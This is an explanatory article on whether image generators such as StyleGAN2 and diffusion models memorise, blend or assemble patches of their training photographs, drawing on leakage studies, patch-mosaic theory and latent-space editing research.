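A smaller GAN, with about a tenth as many parameters, leaked even more when trained on few people, but the leakage stopped abruptly as the number grew. The share of the method's identifications that were correct fell from 80% with 58 people in the training set to under 9% with 111. The researchers suspect that the network ran out of capacity to memorise, which fits the storage arithmetic.

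A GAN can leak someone's identity without reproducing a photograph of them. Some of StyleGAN's faces strongly resembled a real person but differed in pose, expression or lighting from the training photographs of that person. StyleGAN had apparently learned what the person looked like well enough to generate their face in new conditions, although a blend of several warped photographs of the same person might look similar.

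It's not clear how far these findings apply to FFHQ. Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn's *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (2021) describes the dataset's 70,000 photographs as showing 70,000 different people, but Webster and colleagues warned that some people may appear more than once, because nobody had taken specific steps to prevent it. If repeats are rare, FFHQ resembles the most varied training sets in their experiments, where there was little detectable leakage.

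Tinsley and colleagues tested whether faces generated by StyleGAN2 leak information about the people in its training set, FFHQ. They used five face-recognition systems to measure how similar the two faces were in each of 28,547 pairs of FFHQ photographs and 57,094 pairs of one photograph and one generated face. They reasoned that if information had leaked, photographs should be more similar to generated faces than to each other.

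The five systems gave different results. With ArcFace and SphereFace, photographs were closer to generated faces. With FaceNet and the face_recognition package, they were slightly further away. MegaMatcher, the most accurate of the five in a preliminary test, showed no significant difference. With ArcFace, people in the training set were an estimated 6.6 times more likely to be falsely matched with a generated face than with another real person.

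Their experiment can't establish that the training set was the reason. They generated the faces with truncation at ψ = 0.5, which moves each latent code halfway towards the average. A more typical face is likely to be somewhat closer to everybody's, including those of people whose photographs StyleGAN2 never trained on. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have needed to compare the same generated faces with photographs from outside FFHQ. They had 12,004 such photographs but used them only to rank the recognition systems.

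In *Evaluating a face generator from a human perspective*, Pries, Bhulai and van der Mei (2022) reached the more reassuring conclusion that StyleGAN2's faces often do not belong to anyone in FFHQ. They mixed the FFHQ photographs with 100,000 StyleGAN2 faces and used four face-recognition models to group similar faces. If the generated faces were copies of real people, many groups should have contained both kinds of image. However, the models might separate generated images from photographs because of subtle differences in texture, not because they show different people.

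### Why generated faces look average

Psychologists have found that some generated faces are unusually average, but that doesn't mean the generator made them by averaging photographs. The idea that AI averages its photographs is a popular version of the blending explanation. PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026), for example, says that AI uses a huge database of photographs to construct "a statistically average human face".

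*Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people with exceptional face-recognition ability and 89 motivated volunteers could tell AI faces from real ones. According to the security company Bitdefender, the test used 100 real faces and 100 from StyleGAN2. The exceptional group did 7% better than the volunteers. In Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* (2026), Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, described the most advanced AI faces as highly symmetrical, well proportioned and statistically typical.

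The idea that averageness explains why people mistake AI faces for real ones goes back at least to *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), which also used StyleGAN2. The paper drew on a theory that the mind represents faces as points in a space, with typical faces crowded around the centre and distinctive ones further out.

Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness in Synthetic Faces*, measured the averageness of 400 FFHQ photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 faces from an earlier study and 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Software located 478 landmarks on each face. The researchers then aligned the faces and calculated each one's distance from the average real face of the same gender and race. The mean distance was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 and 0.047 for Firefly. Both sets of generated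 faces were significantly more average than the real ones and did not differ significantly from each other, although the most average of all 1,200 faces was a real photograph.

StyleGAN2's faces were about 87% as far from the average face shape as real faces were. If the generator had equally averaged the shapes of two unrelated faces, the figure would typically be only 1/√2, or 71%, and it would be lower still with more faces. A blend could reach 87% only if it heavily favoured one face or combined faces that were already alike.

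Truncation is a better explanation for StyleGAN2. The most direct evidence comes from Pries and colleagues, who analysed 100,000 faces made without truncation and 100,000 made by the same generator at ψ = 0.5. Without truncation, the faces had almost the same distributions of age, gender, race and head rotation as FFHQ. With truncation, they were younger, more often female, and either more symmetrical or looking more directly at the camera. A classifier labelled 57% of the faces as white without truncation and 78% with it, compared with 58% in FFHQ. If the generator averaged unrelated photographs, its faces should have been less varied than FFHQ even without truncation.

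Researchers can add to the effect through the images they select. Dunn and colleagues screened out faces with obvious flaws beforehand, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), and Ivory and Nightingale's images went through similar screening. Flaws are more common in StyleGAN2 faces far from the average latent code, so removing flawed images probably leaves a more typical set of faces.

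Truncation can't explain why Firefly's faces were nearly as average as the GAN faces, however. Ivory and Nightingale attribute the averageness of GAN faces to truncation but note that diffusion models, such as Firefly, don't use it. Firefly's faces may be average because of screening or the portraits that its users asked for. Another 2026 experiment, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found instead that participants rated real faces as less distinctive than diffusion-generated ones. Averageness therefore seems to depend on the generator, its settings and the selection of images, so it is poor evidence that a generator blends photographs.

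### Looking for copied parts

A generated face could look new and still be made of parts copied from the training photographs. If a generator took the eyes from one FFHQ photograph, the nose from another and the mouth from a third, it could make about 343 trillion combinations, nearly all of them faces of people who don't exist. A search for near-copies of the whole face would be unlikely to find the source photographs, and a face-recognition system would probably treat the result as a new person.

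Webster and colleagues began to address this problem in an appendix to their 2019 paper by repeating their search with Progressive GAN but comparing only the area around the eyes or the mouth. If the GAN had memorised these parts, it should have matched the eyes and mouths in its training photographs better than those in new ones. The p-value was 0.69 for mouths and 0.055 for eyes, both above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. The result for eyes is close enough to the more common threshold of 0.05 that the test would be worth repeating with more photographs.

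Even a clear negative result would not completely rule out patch compositing. If a generator had a large enough stock of copied eyes, the eyes in its output might match a stranger's about as well as they match those in its training set, especially at low resolution.

The 2026 study that trained real-or-fake classifiers on separate parts of the face also doesn't show whether GANs learn facial parts or blend photographs, because an eye copied perfectly from a photograph would look real.

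No one appears to have published a part-by-part search of FFHQ for the sources of StyleGAN's faces, although researchers have made patch-level comparisons for GANs that learn from a single image. Such a search would be fairly practical because the faces in FFHQ are aligned. A program could cut out the mouth from each generated face and compare it with the mouths in all 140,000 original and mirrored photographs, allowing for small shifts and changes in lighting. It would also have to run the same search on mouths from real photographs outside the training set, because almost any mouth will have a close match among 140,000. If StyleGAN copied mouths, the generated ones would match the training photographs more closely than the new real ones do.

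## Image generators that do assemble patches of training images

Some image generators assemble their output from patches of training images, or come close to doing so. One copies every patch from a single photograph. A patch-copying formula can closely predict the images produced by some small diffusion models, including ones trained on faces. Both cases show how convincing a composite can look and what evidence would reveal one in StyleGAN.

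### Copying patches from a single photograph

GPNN (Generative Patch Nearest-Neighbor) makes new versions of a photograph by rearranging its patches. Granot, Feinstein and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Drop the GAN* as an alternative to SinGAN, a GAN that trains on a single image. GPNN has no neural network and needs no training.

The program first makes a series of smaller copies of the photograph, each reduced by a factor of 4/3, until a patch of 7×7 pixels covers about half the height of the smallest copy. It adds random noise to that copy, which scrambles the layout, and uses the result as its first guess. It then improves the guess in six steps:

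1. Cut overlapping 7×7 patches from three images: "queries" from the guess, "values" from the sharp photograph at the current size, and "keys" from a blurred version of that photograph. Each key has a matching value from the same position. At the smallest size, the keys and values are identical.
2. Calculate D(i,j), the mean squared difference between query i and key j.
3. Turn each difference into a score, S(i,j) = D(i,j) / (α + m(j)), where m(j) is the difference between key j and the query most similar to it.
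4. For each query, find the key with the lowest score.
5. Replace the query with the value that matches this key.
6. Combine the overlapping patches by taking a weighted average at each pixel.

The program runs these steps ten times, enlarges the result by 4/3, and uses it as the guess for the next size up. Enlarging blurs the image, so the program compares blurred patches with blurred patches before pasting in sharp ones.

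The score in the third step favours parts of the photograph that are missing from the guess. Suppose α is 0.005 and two keys both differ from a query by 0.2. If the guess already contains a perfect match for the first key, that key's score is 0.2/0.005 = 40. If the closest match for the second key differs by 0.1, its score is 0.2/0.105, or about 1.9. The program chooses the second key because its score is lower.

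Pictures made this way can look realistic. Granot and colleagues showed people a real photograph next to a generated one, with no time limit, and asked which was real. On a set of 50 photographs of places, people mistook GPNN's images for the real ones 38.7% of the time and SinGAN's 22.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. GPNN took about two seconds per image, while SinGAN took over an hour. Since GPNN's composites often fooled people, a realistic image is not evidence against compositing, although a face allows much less rearrangement than a landscape.

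Under the heading "Are GANs 'Fancy Nearest Neighbors Extractors'?", Granot and colleagues also tested whether SinGAN copies patches from its source photograph, as GPNN does. They measured how much each patch in a generated image differed from the most similar patch in the source photograph. They repeated the measurement for a second real photograph of the same scene, taken from a slightly different position or at a different time. GPNN's differences were concentrated at zero, as expected from copying. SinGAN's were distributed more like those of the second photograph, and the researchers concluded that GANs can generate new patches.

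The blur and artifacts in SinGAN's images weaken this conclusion. A blurred copy of a patch no longer matches its source exactly, so a histogram of differences can't separate new patches from damaged copies. The test also covered only two source photographs. Still, a GAN trained on a single image has about as much opportunity to copy as any GAN could, and SinGAN did not behave like a program that copies patches.

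### Why an ideal diffusion model would return its training images

Diffusion models are a more relevant case because they learn from thousands of images. Training adds noise to a photograph and adjusts a network to minimize the squared error in its estimate of the original. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the network's estimate each time.

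For a finite training set, the best possible guess has an exact formula. If y is the noisy image, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and x(1), x(2) and so on are the training photographs, then

best guess = a(1)·x(1) + a(2)·x(2) + …, with a(k) proportional to exp(−‖y − x(k)‖² / 2σ²)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so every guess is a pixel blend of the training photographs. The noise determines how even the blend is. Suppose two photographs have squared distances from y of 100 and 120. When σ² is 100, the closer photograph gets 52% of the weight. When σ² is 1, it gets more than 99.99%.

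Each step moves the noisy image towards the current guess. If the image is slightly closer to one photograph than to the others, that photograph gets more weight, which brings the image closer still. By the end, one photograph has all the weight. A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore start by blending training photographs pixel by pixel and finish by reproducing one of them.

### Patch mosaics

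Real diffusion models often produce new images, so their networks must deviate from the ideal formula. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this deviation to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere.

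They worked out the best guess that a network can make under each restriction:

- With equivariance alone, the model can only return training images, possibly shifted.
- With locality alone, every pixel has its own set of weights, calculated by comparing the window around it with the same region of each training image. One eye can then converge on one photograph and the chin on another.
- With both, a window can match a patch from any position in any training image. Most networks surround the image with zeros, so windows near an edge match only patches at the same distance from that edge.

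Kamb and Ganguli call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic. They proved that if generation converges, each pixel takes the exact value at the centre of the training patch most similar to the window around that pixel.

The simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white, and windows of 3×3 pixels. Each output pixel must be black or white and match the majority of the window centred on it. A white stripe two pixels wide is allowed, because a window centred on a pixel in the stripe contains six white pixels and three black ones, but a stripe one pixel wide is not, because those counts are reversed. The number of allowed images grows exponentially with image size, although the training set contains only two.

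To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to trained networks and to their formulas, then compared the finished images pixel by pixel. They set the window sizes from the trained networks' behaviour, starting large and shrinking to 3×3 by the end. The table gives the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is perfect agreement. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, here reduced to 32×32 pixels.

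| Network and training set | Patches from any position | Patches from the same position | Whole training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| UNet, CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| UNet with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The ResNet is a plain convolutional network whose windows can be no larger than 17×17 pixels. The UNet shrinks the image and enlarges it again, so its windows can cover the whole image. Attention layers let distant parts of an image influence each other directly, which the theory doesn't allow for. Kamb and Ganguli say the network with attention often carves a coherent object out of the mosaic their formula predicts.

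These predictions of individual images are the best evidence that a neural network can act like a patch compositor. But the score of 0.96 came from the ResNet, the weaker of the two face generators. The UNet's faces had more structure, and the best patch formula for them reached 0.90. The portraits were also only 32×32 pixels. A 3×3 window covers the same share of such a portrait as a 96×96 patch does of a 1024×1024 StyleGAN2 face, so a high r² is little evidence of how a generator produces fine details such as eyelashes.

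The UNet matched the formula better when the formula could only use patches from the same position in the training images. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that this happens because eyes, noses and mouths appear in similar places throughout CelebA. The network can use its large windows to determine where each pixel is, so it is unlikely to put a patch from the mouth region on the forehead.

### Disagreements about the mosaic theory

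Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, developed a similar patch model at about the same time and tested it on FFHQ at 64×64 pixels. For each patch of a noisy face, their program averages the corresponding patches of the training photographs, giving more weight to closer matches. It then averages the overlapping patches to produce a guess at the whole face. These guesses matched a trained network's much more closely than the ideal formula's did.

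Complete faces were harder for the patch model. When it started from the same noise as the trained network, the overall composition was similar. In one example, both produced a brown-haired person against a blue background. But small errors built up over the steps and left obvious artifacts in the patch model's faces. The trained network must have some way of preventing or correcting those errors that the patch model lacks.

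Niedoba and colleagues also found local behaviour in diffusion transformers, which aren't built from convolutions, so convolutions are less likely to be the cause. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that networks learn this behaviour from the training images, in which nearby pixels tend to vary together.

Their main comparison is with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that is restricted to weighted sums. It splits a noisy image into the principal components of the training set and multiplies each component by

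λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the component's variance across the training images. Components that vary much more than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and weaker ones disappear. For aligned portraits, these components are eigenfaces.

This simple filter matched a trained UNet better than the earlier patch models did. On a set of centred celebrity portraits, the regions that influenced an output pixel could extend across both eyes and were not compact patches. Lukoianov and colleagues got the closest match by replacing the square windows in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the training images. For aligned faces, the best of these models therefore still combines training photographs, but the choice of photographs depends on information from distant parts of the face.

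The choice of network also affects whether a generator copies its training images. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a UNet on the same 1,000 CelebA portraits. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, made fairly realistic new faces. Shrinking it four times gave mostly copies of the training portraits, and shrinking it twice gave badly distorted faces. A version with fewer channels made blurry faces, although its windows were the same size as the standard version's. The training images and window size therefore can't fully explain these differences. Since one extra layer was enough to make the network mostly copy, findings about diffusion models can't be assumed to hold for StyleGAN.

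*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extended the original theory to UNets with attention and to diffusion transformers. Patch models predicted individual images from these networks with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, but only early in training. Agreement peaked after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the training set and then slowly declined.

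They also derived that a patch model trained on N images starts to reproduce whole training images when a window carries more information about the underlying image than the logarithm of N. For the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ, the limit is about 16 bits, just enough to single out one photograph. A window reveals more as the noise fades, so it has to shrink during generation to stay below the limit.

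In another experiment, they trained separate networks on two sets of images with none in common and gave them the same starting noise. The networks produced nearly identical pictures, and so did patch models built from the two sets. A patch that appears in both pictures can't depend on one particular photograph, so many different photographs must contain a patch similar enough to replace it. The mosaic theory therefore describes these images, but it doesn't show that the networks store or retrieve anyone's eye or chin.

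Researchers still disagree about how much the theory explains. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes it as, in a sense, an exact solution for how such networks train. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it unclear how limited capacity, the training procedure and the architecture interact to prevent copying.

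### Whether the theory carries over to StyleGAN

StyleGAN2 is also a convolutional network trained on aligned faces, but the derivation, which relies on features of diffusion models that StyleGAN2 lacks, does not show that it makes mosaics too.

The first difference between diffusion models and GANs is the training objective. A diffusion network is trained against the photograph as it was before noise was added, so every pixel has a correct value, and the patch formula follows from minimising the squared error. Adversarial training doesn't pair latent codes with photographs. The discriminator receives the complete image, so a mismatch between two distant parts of a face can count against the generator even if each part looks perfect on its own. Substituting StyleGAN's objective into Kamb and Ganguli's derivation therefore doesn't produce a patch formula.

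Diffusion models and StyleGAN2 also differ in their random input. A diffusion model that makes 32×32 colour images starts from 3,072 random numbers, three for each pixel. Distant parts of the picture start from different numbers, so they can come to match different training images. In StyleGAN2, both eyes depend on the same 512 numbers in w.

This rules out independent choices as the source of most facial structure, but not patch compositing. A generator could use w to select a matching set of patches for the entire face, much as someone using a photofit kit chooses strips that go together. Something like Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics is most likely to be found in fine details such as individual hairs, because they depend on StyleGAN2's added noise, which differs from one position to the next.

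StyleGAN2's windows are also very large. The convolution on the 4×4 grid extends a quarter of the image's width in each direction. The two on the 8×8 grid add 2/8, the two on the 16×16 grid add 2/16, and so on:

1/4 + 2/8 + 2/16 + … + 2/1024 ≈ 3/4

A pixel near the centre can therefore depend on the whole face. This alone is weak evidence against a mosaic, because the UNet's windows also covered the whole image, yet a patch formula still predicted its faces fairly well. The shared latent code is the more important difference.

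### What GAN theory says about memorisation

A theorem about GANs seems to give more direct support to the idea that they copy. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 proof by Yang and E that the distribution a GAN learns must eventually either diverge, meaning that training never settles, or converge to the distribution of the training data. With a finite training set, a generator that converges this way produces only the training images.

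The theorem describes what happens if training continues forever, and its proof simplifies the GAN by replacing the generator network with a probability distribution that training can reshape freely. StyleGAN2's generator is much less flexible, and its parameters can't hold all the FFHQ photographs. NVIDIA also stopped training it after a finite number of images. Yang and E showed that stopping early can give a good approximation of the true distribution without the enormous training set that high-dimensional data would otherwise require.

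A GAN may still partly memorise its training images. Bai and colleagues compared 2,000 images from BigGAN, trained on CIFAR-10, with real images that it had not trained on. The generated images tended to be closer to the training set than the real ones were. Some of the gap may arise because the real images came from a separate collection, CIFAR-10.1. Bai and colleagues also suggest that a GAN can start memorising the easier categories while still learning the harder ones.

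They then changed the training procedure so that each generator update discarded generated images that were too similar to a training image. This reduced memorisation, in many cases with no loss of quality, so good images evidently don't have to be near-copies.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect faces assembled from different people's eyes and mouths, because at the limit a GAN would retrieve complete photographs. The experiments with held-back portraits showed little sign that face GANs trained on large datasets get close to that limit.

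### What a patch model of StyleGAN would have to predict

No one can predict from the training photographs alone which face StyleGAN will make from a given z. If R is a rotation of the 512-dimensional space of z, then Rz has the same normal distribution as z. A generator that makes G(Rz) thus produces the same collection of faces as one that makes G(z), but from different inputs, and both have the same value of V against any discriminator. Which face comes from which z therefore depends on accidents of training, such as the generator's initial weights.

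Diffusion models don't have this problem to the same degree, because the starting noise and the finished image share a pixel grid. To make a comparable prediction for StyleGAN, researchers would need a rule that turns w into a choice of patches, which they could fit to some generated faces and test on others. The rule would need to be simple, since a sufficiently complex one would be another face generator. If the simplest successful rule had a separate variable for choosing the mouth, StyleGAN would be both combining patches and representing facial parts, as a photofit kit does.

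A convincing patch model would also have to outperform simple alternatives. In Kamb and Ganguli's portrait experiments, predictions from whole training images reached an r² of about 0.5, and the Wiener filter, which doesn't use patches, did better than several patch models. For StyleGAN, the obvious alternatives are the nearest training photograph and a weighted sum of eigenfaces. The comparison should score fine detail separately, because broad areas of light and dark can produce a high r² even when the eyes and mouth are wrong.

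The patches should also depend on which photographs the generator trained on. If researchers trained StyleGAN2 on a random half of FFHQ, any copied patches should match that half more closely than the other. Very small patches would probably match both halves equally well, since any large collection of portraits contains a close match for nearly every small piece of skin. Anyone proposing a patch model would have to specify the patch size at which the difference appears, such as a few eyelashes or an entire eye.

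## What changes when the latent code is moved

A patch model of StyleGAN would have to predict entire faces from their latent codes. It is easier to predict how a face changes when its code changes, and researchers have had much more success with that.

### Moving from one face to another

To interpolate between two faces, a program takes their codes w₁ and w₂ and generates a face from each of several points on the line between them:

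w(t) = (1 − t)·w₁ + t·w₂, with t rising from 0 to 1

When the latent code is moved from one face's code to another's, the images StyleGAN produces in between usually look like single faces. Averaging the pixels of the two faces would produce double contours wherever the features didn't line up. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched for codes that reproduce real portraits, interpolated between them, and thought the results might be better than those of the best morphing methods of the time. The most informative pairs are faces that look in different directions or have different jaws and hair, because the eyes are in nearly the same place in every FFHQ photograph.

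The line can also continue past the average face. Karras and colleagues did this in their 2018 paper by setting ψ below zero in the truncation formula, which puts the code on the opposite side of the average. The resulting "anti-face" often faced the opposite direction and differed in age, colouring, hair length and gender. The equivalent operation on pixels, subtracting a portrait from twice the average portrait, would produce something like a photographic negative.

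This evidence is most directly against the idea that the generator averages the two end images. The generator could still blend a different set of training photographs at each point in the interpolation, but then ghosting should be common in its faces generally, not just in those near the middle.

A generator that warped photographs before blending them would pass the test, and so would one that used whole-face factors or represented facial parts. A generator that composited patches could also pass if it changed the patches gradually and hid the seams.

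### How smooth the path is

Karras and colleagues introduced perceptual path length to measure how abruptly images change along such a path. For the spaces Z and W, it is

l(Z) = average of d(G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε))) / ε²

l(W) = average of d(g(lerp(w₁, w₂; t)), g(lerp(w₁, w₂; t + ε))) / ε²

Here g is the synthesis network, t is a random position on the path, and ε is a step of 0.0001. The distance d compares the two images' activations in an image classifier, with weights chosen to match human judgments of similarity. It grows with the square of the change, so the formula divides by ε². Lerp interpolates along a straight line and slerp along an arc. Paths in Z use slerp because random codes there lie at about the same distance from the origin, and a straight line would cut through a region they almost never reach.

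The researchers averaged 100,000 samples for each model, cropping the images to the face. A "traditional" generator in their comparison receives the code only at its first layer.

| Generator | Space | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 |
| Traditional, eight-layer mapping network | Z | 896.2 |
| Traditional, eight-layer mapping network | W | 324.5 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 |
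| Style-based, eight-layer mapping network | W | 234.0 |

The second and third rows compare Z and W within a single generator. The path in W was 64% shorter, which fits the idea that the mapping network accounts for much of the curvature. Comparing StyleGAN's W with the traditional generator's Z is less straightforward, because the noise inputs greatly affected the path length in W. It was 446.2 before the researchers added noise, longer than the traditional generator's, and 200.5 afterward. Training on style mixtures then raised it slightly.

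A low path length is strong evidence against abrupt retrieval. Suppose every path contained one sudden switch between two photographs at a perceptual distance of 0.3. Only one sample in 10,000 would land on a switch, but each of those would contribute 0.3/ε², or 30 million, so the average would be 3,000. However, a low path length can't rule out pixel blending, because a simple cross-fade also changes only a little at each step, even as it passes through ghostly faces.

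Smoothness is also weaker evidence in StyleGAN2, whose training directly penalises uneven changes.

### Swapping styles between layers

Karras and colleagues also tested style mixing, taking the styles for one group of layers from face A and the rest from face B:

| Layers taken from face A | Grid sizes | What came from face A |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4×4 to 8×8 | Pose, general hairstyle, face shape, glasses |
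| Middle | 16×16 to 32×32 | Smaller facial features, hairstyle, whether the eyes are open |
| Fine | 64×64 to 1024×1024 | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture |

Replacing face B's coarse styles with face A's produced a face with A's pose but B's colours and finer features. The generator must therefore have drawn B's features in new positions, which averaging the two faces' pixels can't do. An active appearance model, which blends photographs after warping them, can do this by combining one person's shape with another's texture, so the result doesn't rule out that kind of blending.

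Each group of layers controls features at a particular scale rather than a particular facial part. No group controls only the mouth or only the nose, and the shape of the face and the state of the eyes depend on different groups. Similarly, in a model that generates images of bedrooms, the coarse styles controlled the camera's viewpoint, the middle styles the furniture, and the fine styles the colours and materials.

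This separation partly comes from training on mixtures. When four codes were mixed in one image, FID was 9.03 for a generator trained on mixtures 90% of the time and 17.41 for one never trained on them. With a single code, the two scored almost the same.

### Finding a direction with labels

Interpolation changes everything that differs between two faces. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, looked for directions that change one chosen attribute on any face. Their method has five steps:

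1. Generate 500,000 faces and keep their latent codes.
2. Use a separate network, trained on labelled celebrity portraits, to score each face for smiling, age, gender and glasses. The same network locates five landmarks, from which the program calculates the head's pose.
3. For each attribute, select the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a hyperplane that separates the codes of the two groups. A hyperplane is a flat boundary, like a straight line that divides a sheet of paper but in 512 dimensions.
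5. Edit any face by moving its code at right angles to the boundary: w′ = w + αn, where n is the boundary's normal and α is the size of the step.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested the hyperplanes on Progressive GAN's codes in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, an earlier version of the work. The hyperplanes separated clear cases well, with accuracy ranging from 95.6% for glasses to 100% for pose on cases held back from the fitting. They were less accurate on the 480,000 faces that step 3 had left out, ranging from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Moving a code along the pose direction turned the head gradually, although the labels only distinguished left from right. Very large steps turned the face into a different person.

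For StyleGAN, Shen and colleagues also applied each direction to a few layers at a time. The table gives the change in each attribute's score when they moved the code along its direction:

| Layers changed | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
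| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pose depends mostly on layers 0 and 1, which work on the 4×4 grid. Smiling depends on layers 2 to 5, while age is spread over layers 2 to 7. The results for pose and glasses agree with the style-mixing experiment, which used no labels.

Smiling is the attribute most closely tied to one facial part, and editing it changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network. But a smile score doesn't measure whether the cheeks, eyes or nose also changed, and a latent direction that works in a few layers may still affect the whole face.

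The attributes were often correlated. Moving Progressive GAN's code towards greater age raised the age score by 0.50 and the male score by 0.35. Its training photographs had similar correlations, so the generator had probably learned them from the data. To separate two attributes with directions n₁ and n₂, the researchers removed the part of n₁ that lies along n₂:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Making the attribute directions perpendicular worked well for Progressive GAN but had almost no effect in StyleGAN's W space, where they were already nearly perpendicular. Ageing a face in W barely changed its gender score but raised its glasses score by 0.20. Moving along one direction can therefore change other attributes even when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

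A usable direction isn't necessarily one of the variables that the generator builds faces from. The researchers labelled 4,000 flawed Progressive GAN images by hand and found a direction that repaired many kinds of flaw, but image quality isn't a component of a face. They also chose the five attributes themselves, so it isn't surprising that they found few directions for facial parts.

### Finding directions without labels

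Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, avoided choosing the attributes in advance. They generated a million codes in W and ran principal component analysis on them. They then moved along each component, sometimes in only a few layers, and named the effects they saw. These are some of the directions they found in face models, with the components numbered from 0:

| Component | Layers | What changes | Extent |
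|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | Apparent gender | Whole face |
| 1 | 0–2 | Head rotation | Whole face |
| 4 | 5–17 | Lighting | Whole image |
| 37 | 0–4 | Roundness of the face | Whole face |
| 20 | 6 | Wrinkles | Skin across the face |
| 0 | 8 | Makeup | Several parts |
| 11 | 0–4 | Height of the hairline | Hair |
| 21 | 2–4 | Baldness | Hair |
| 10 | 7–8 | Hair colour | Hair |

The researchers also found a lipstick direction, which changes the mouth's colour but not its shape. The largest components affected the whole face and often mixed several properties. Component 1, for example, changed both head rotation and gender until the researchers restricted it to the first three layers.

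The directions that are easiest to find, with or without labels, mostly change the whole face. They are good evidence that the generator has learned regularities across many faces, since random directions in W had no such distinct effects. They don't show that it has separate variables for eyes, noses and mouths.

They don't show that such variables are missing, either. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the codes vary along them, so a variable that only adjusts the nose could rank low. It also can't separate variables with equal variance. If one direction in W controlled the width of the mouth and another the width of the nose, and both varied equally, two mixtures of them would fit the data just as well.

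In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace's edits could be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. Some of the entanglement therefore comes from the method of analysis rather than the generator.

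The effect of a direction can also depend on the face. Härkönen and colleagues' wrinkle direction aged adults but did almost nothing to a child, and their makeup and lipstick directions had little effect on male faces. A photofit kit, by contrast, could put the same lipsticked mouth on any face. StyleGAN2 seems to have learned which combinations of properties are common in its training photographs, so it can't vary each property freely.

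### Searching for a direction that changes one part

Later researchers searched for local directions explicitly. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, drew a rough box around part of one generated face. They then looked for the direction n that changes the pixels inside the box as much as possible relative to those outside it, by maximising

‖J(in)·n‖² / ‖J(out)·n‖²

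Each J is a table of how fast each pixel changes as each number in the code changes. In StyleGAN2, the search found directions that resized the nose, closed the eyes, turned the gaze sideways, closed the mouth or added lipstick. The same directions worked on other faces, so they are better evidence that the generator represents facial parts than anything in the GANSpace table.

However, some direction will maximise this ratio for any box, even one that covers half a nose and some cheek. A useful control would compare boxes around real parts with same-sized boxes that cut across them. If StyleGAN2 organises its variables by part, the boxes around real parts should give higher ratios and directions that transfer better to other faces.

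Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, used a similar method, with software that outlines facial parts and locates landmarks. They found directions for the shape of the mouth and eyes and the colour of the lips, although some edits also changed other regions. When they looked for ways to change the mouth alone, they found only a few with much effect in Z and W, but many more in W+ and the style channels. Edits in these last two spaces can use combinations that no single w would produce, so it is less clear what they show about ordinary generated faces.

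### Cats and cars in a face generator

Abdal and colleagues' main experiment shows how much freedom W+ allows. They searched the W+ space of a StyleGAN trained only on FFHQ for codes that reproduced 25 images of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The search adjusted all 9,216 numbers in each code over 5,000 steps to reduce the differences between the generated and target images, measured in both pixels and an image classifier's activations.

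Image2StyleGAN found recognisable matches for all five kinds of image. The error was about 2.4 times as high for cats as for human faces, 4 times as high for cars and 11 times as high for paintings. Searching in the latent space W didn't give reasonable results, and a network with random weights did worse than the trained one. The filters StyleGAN had learned from faces were apparently general enough to draw other things.

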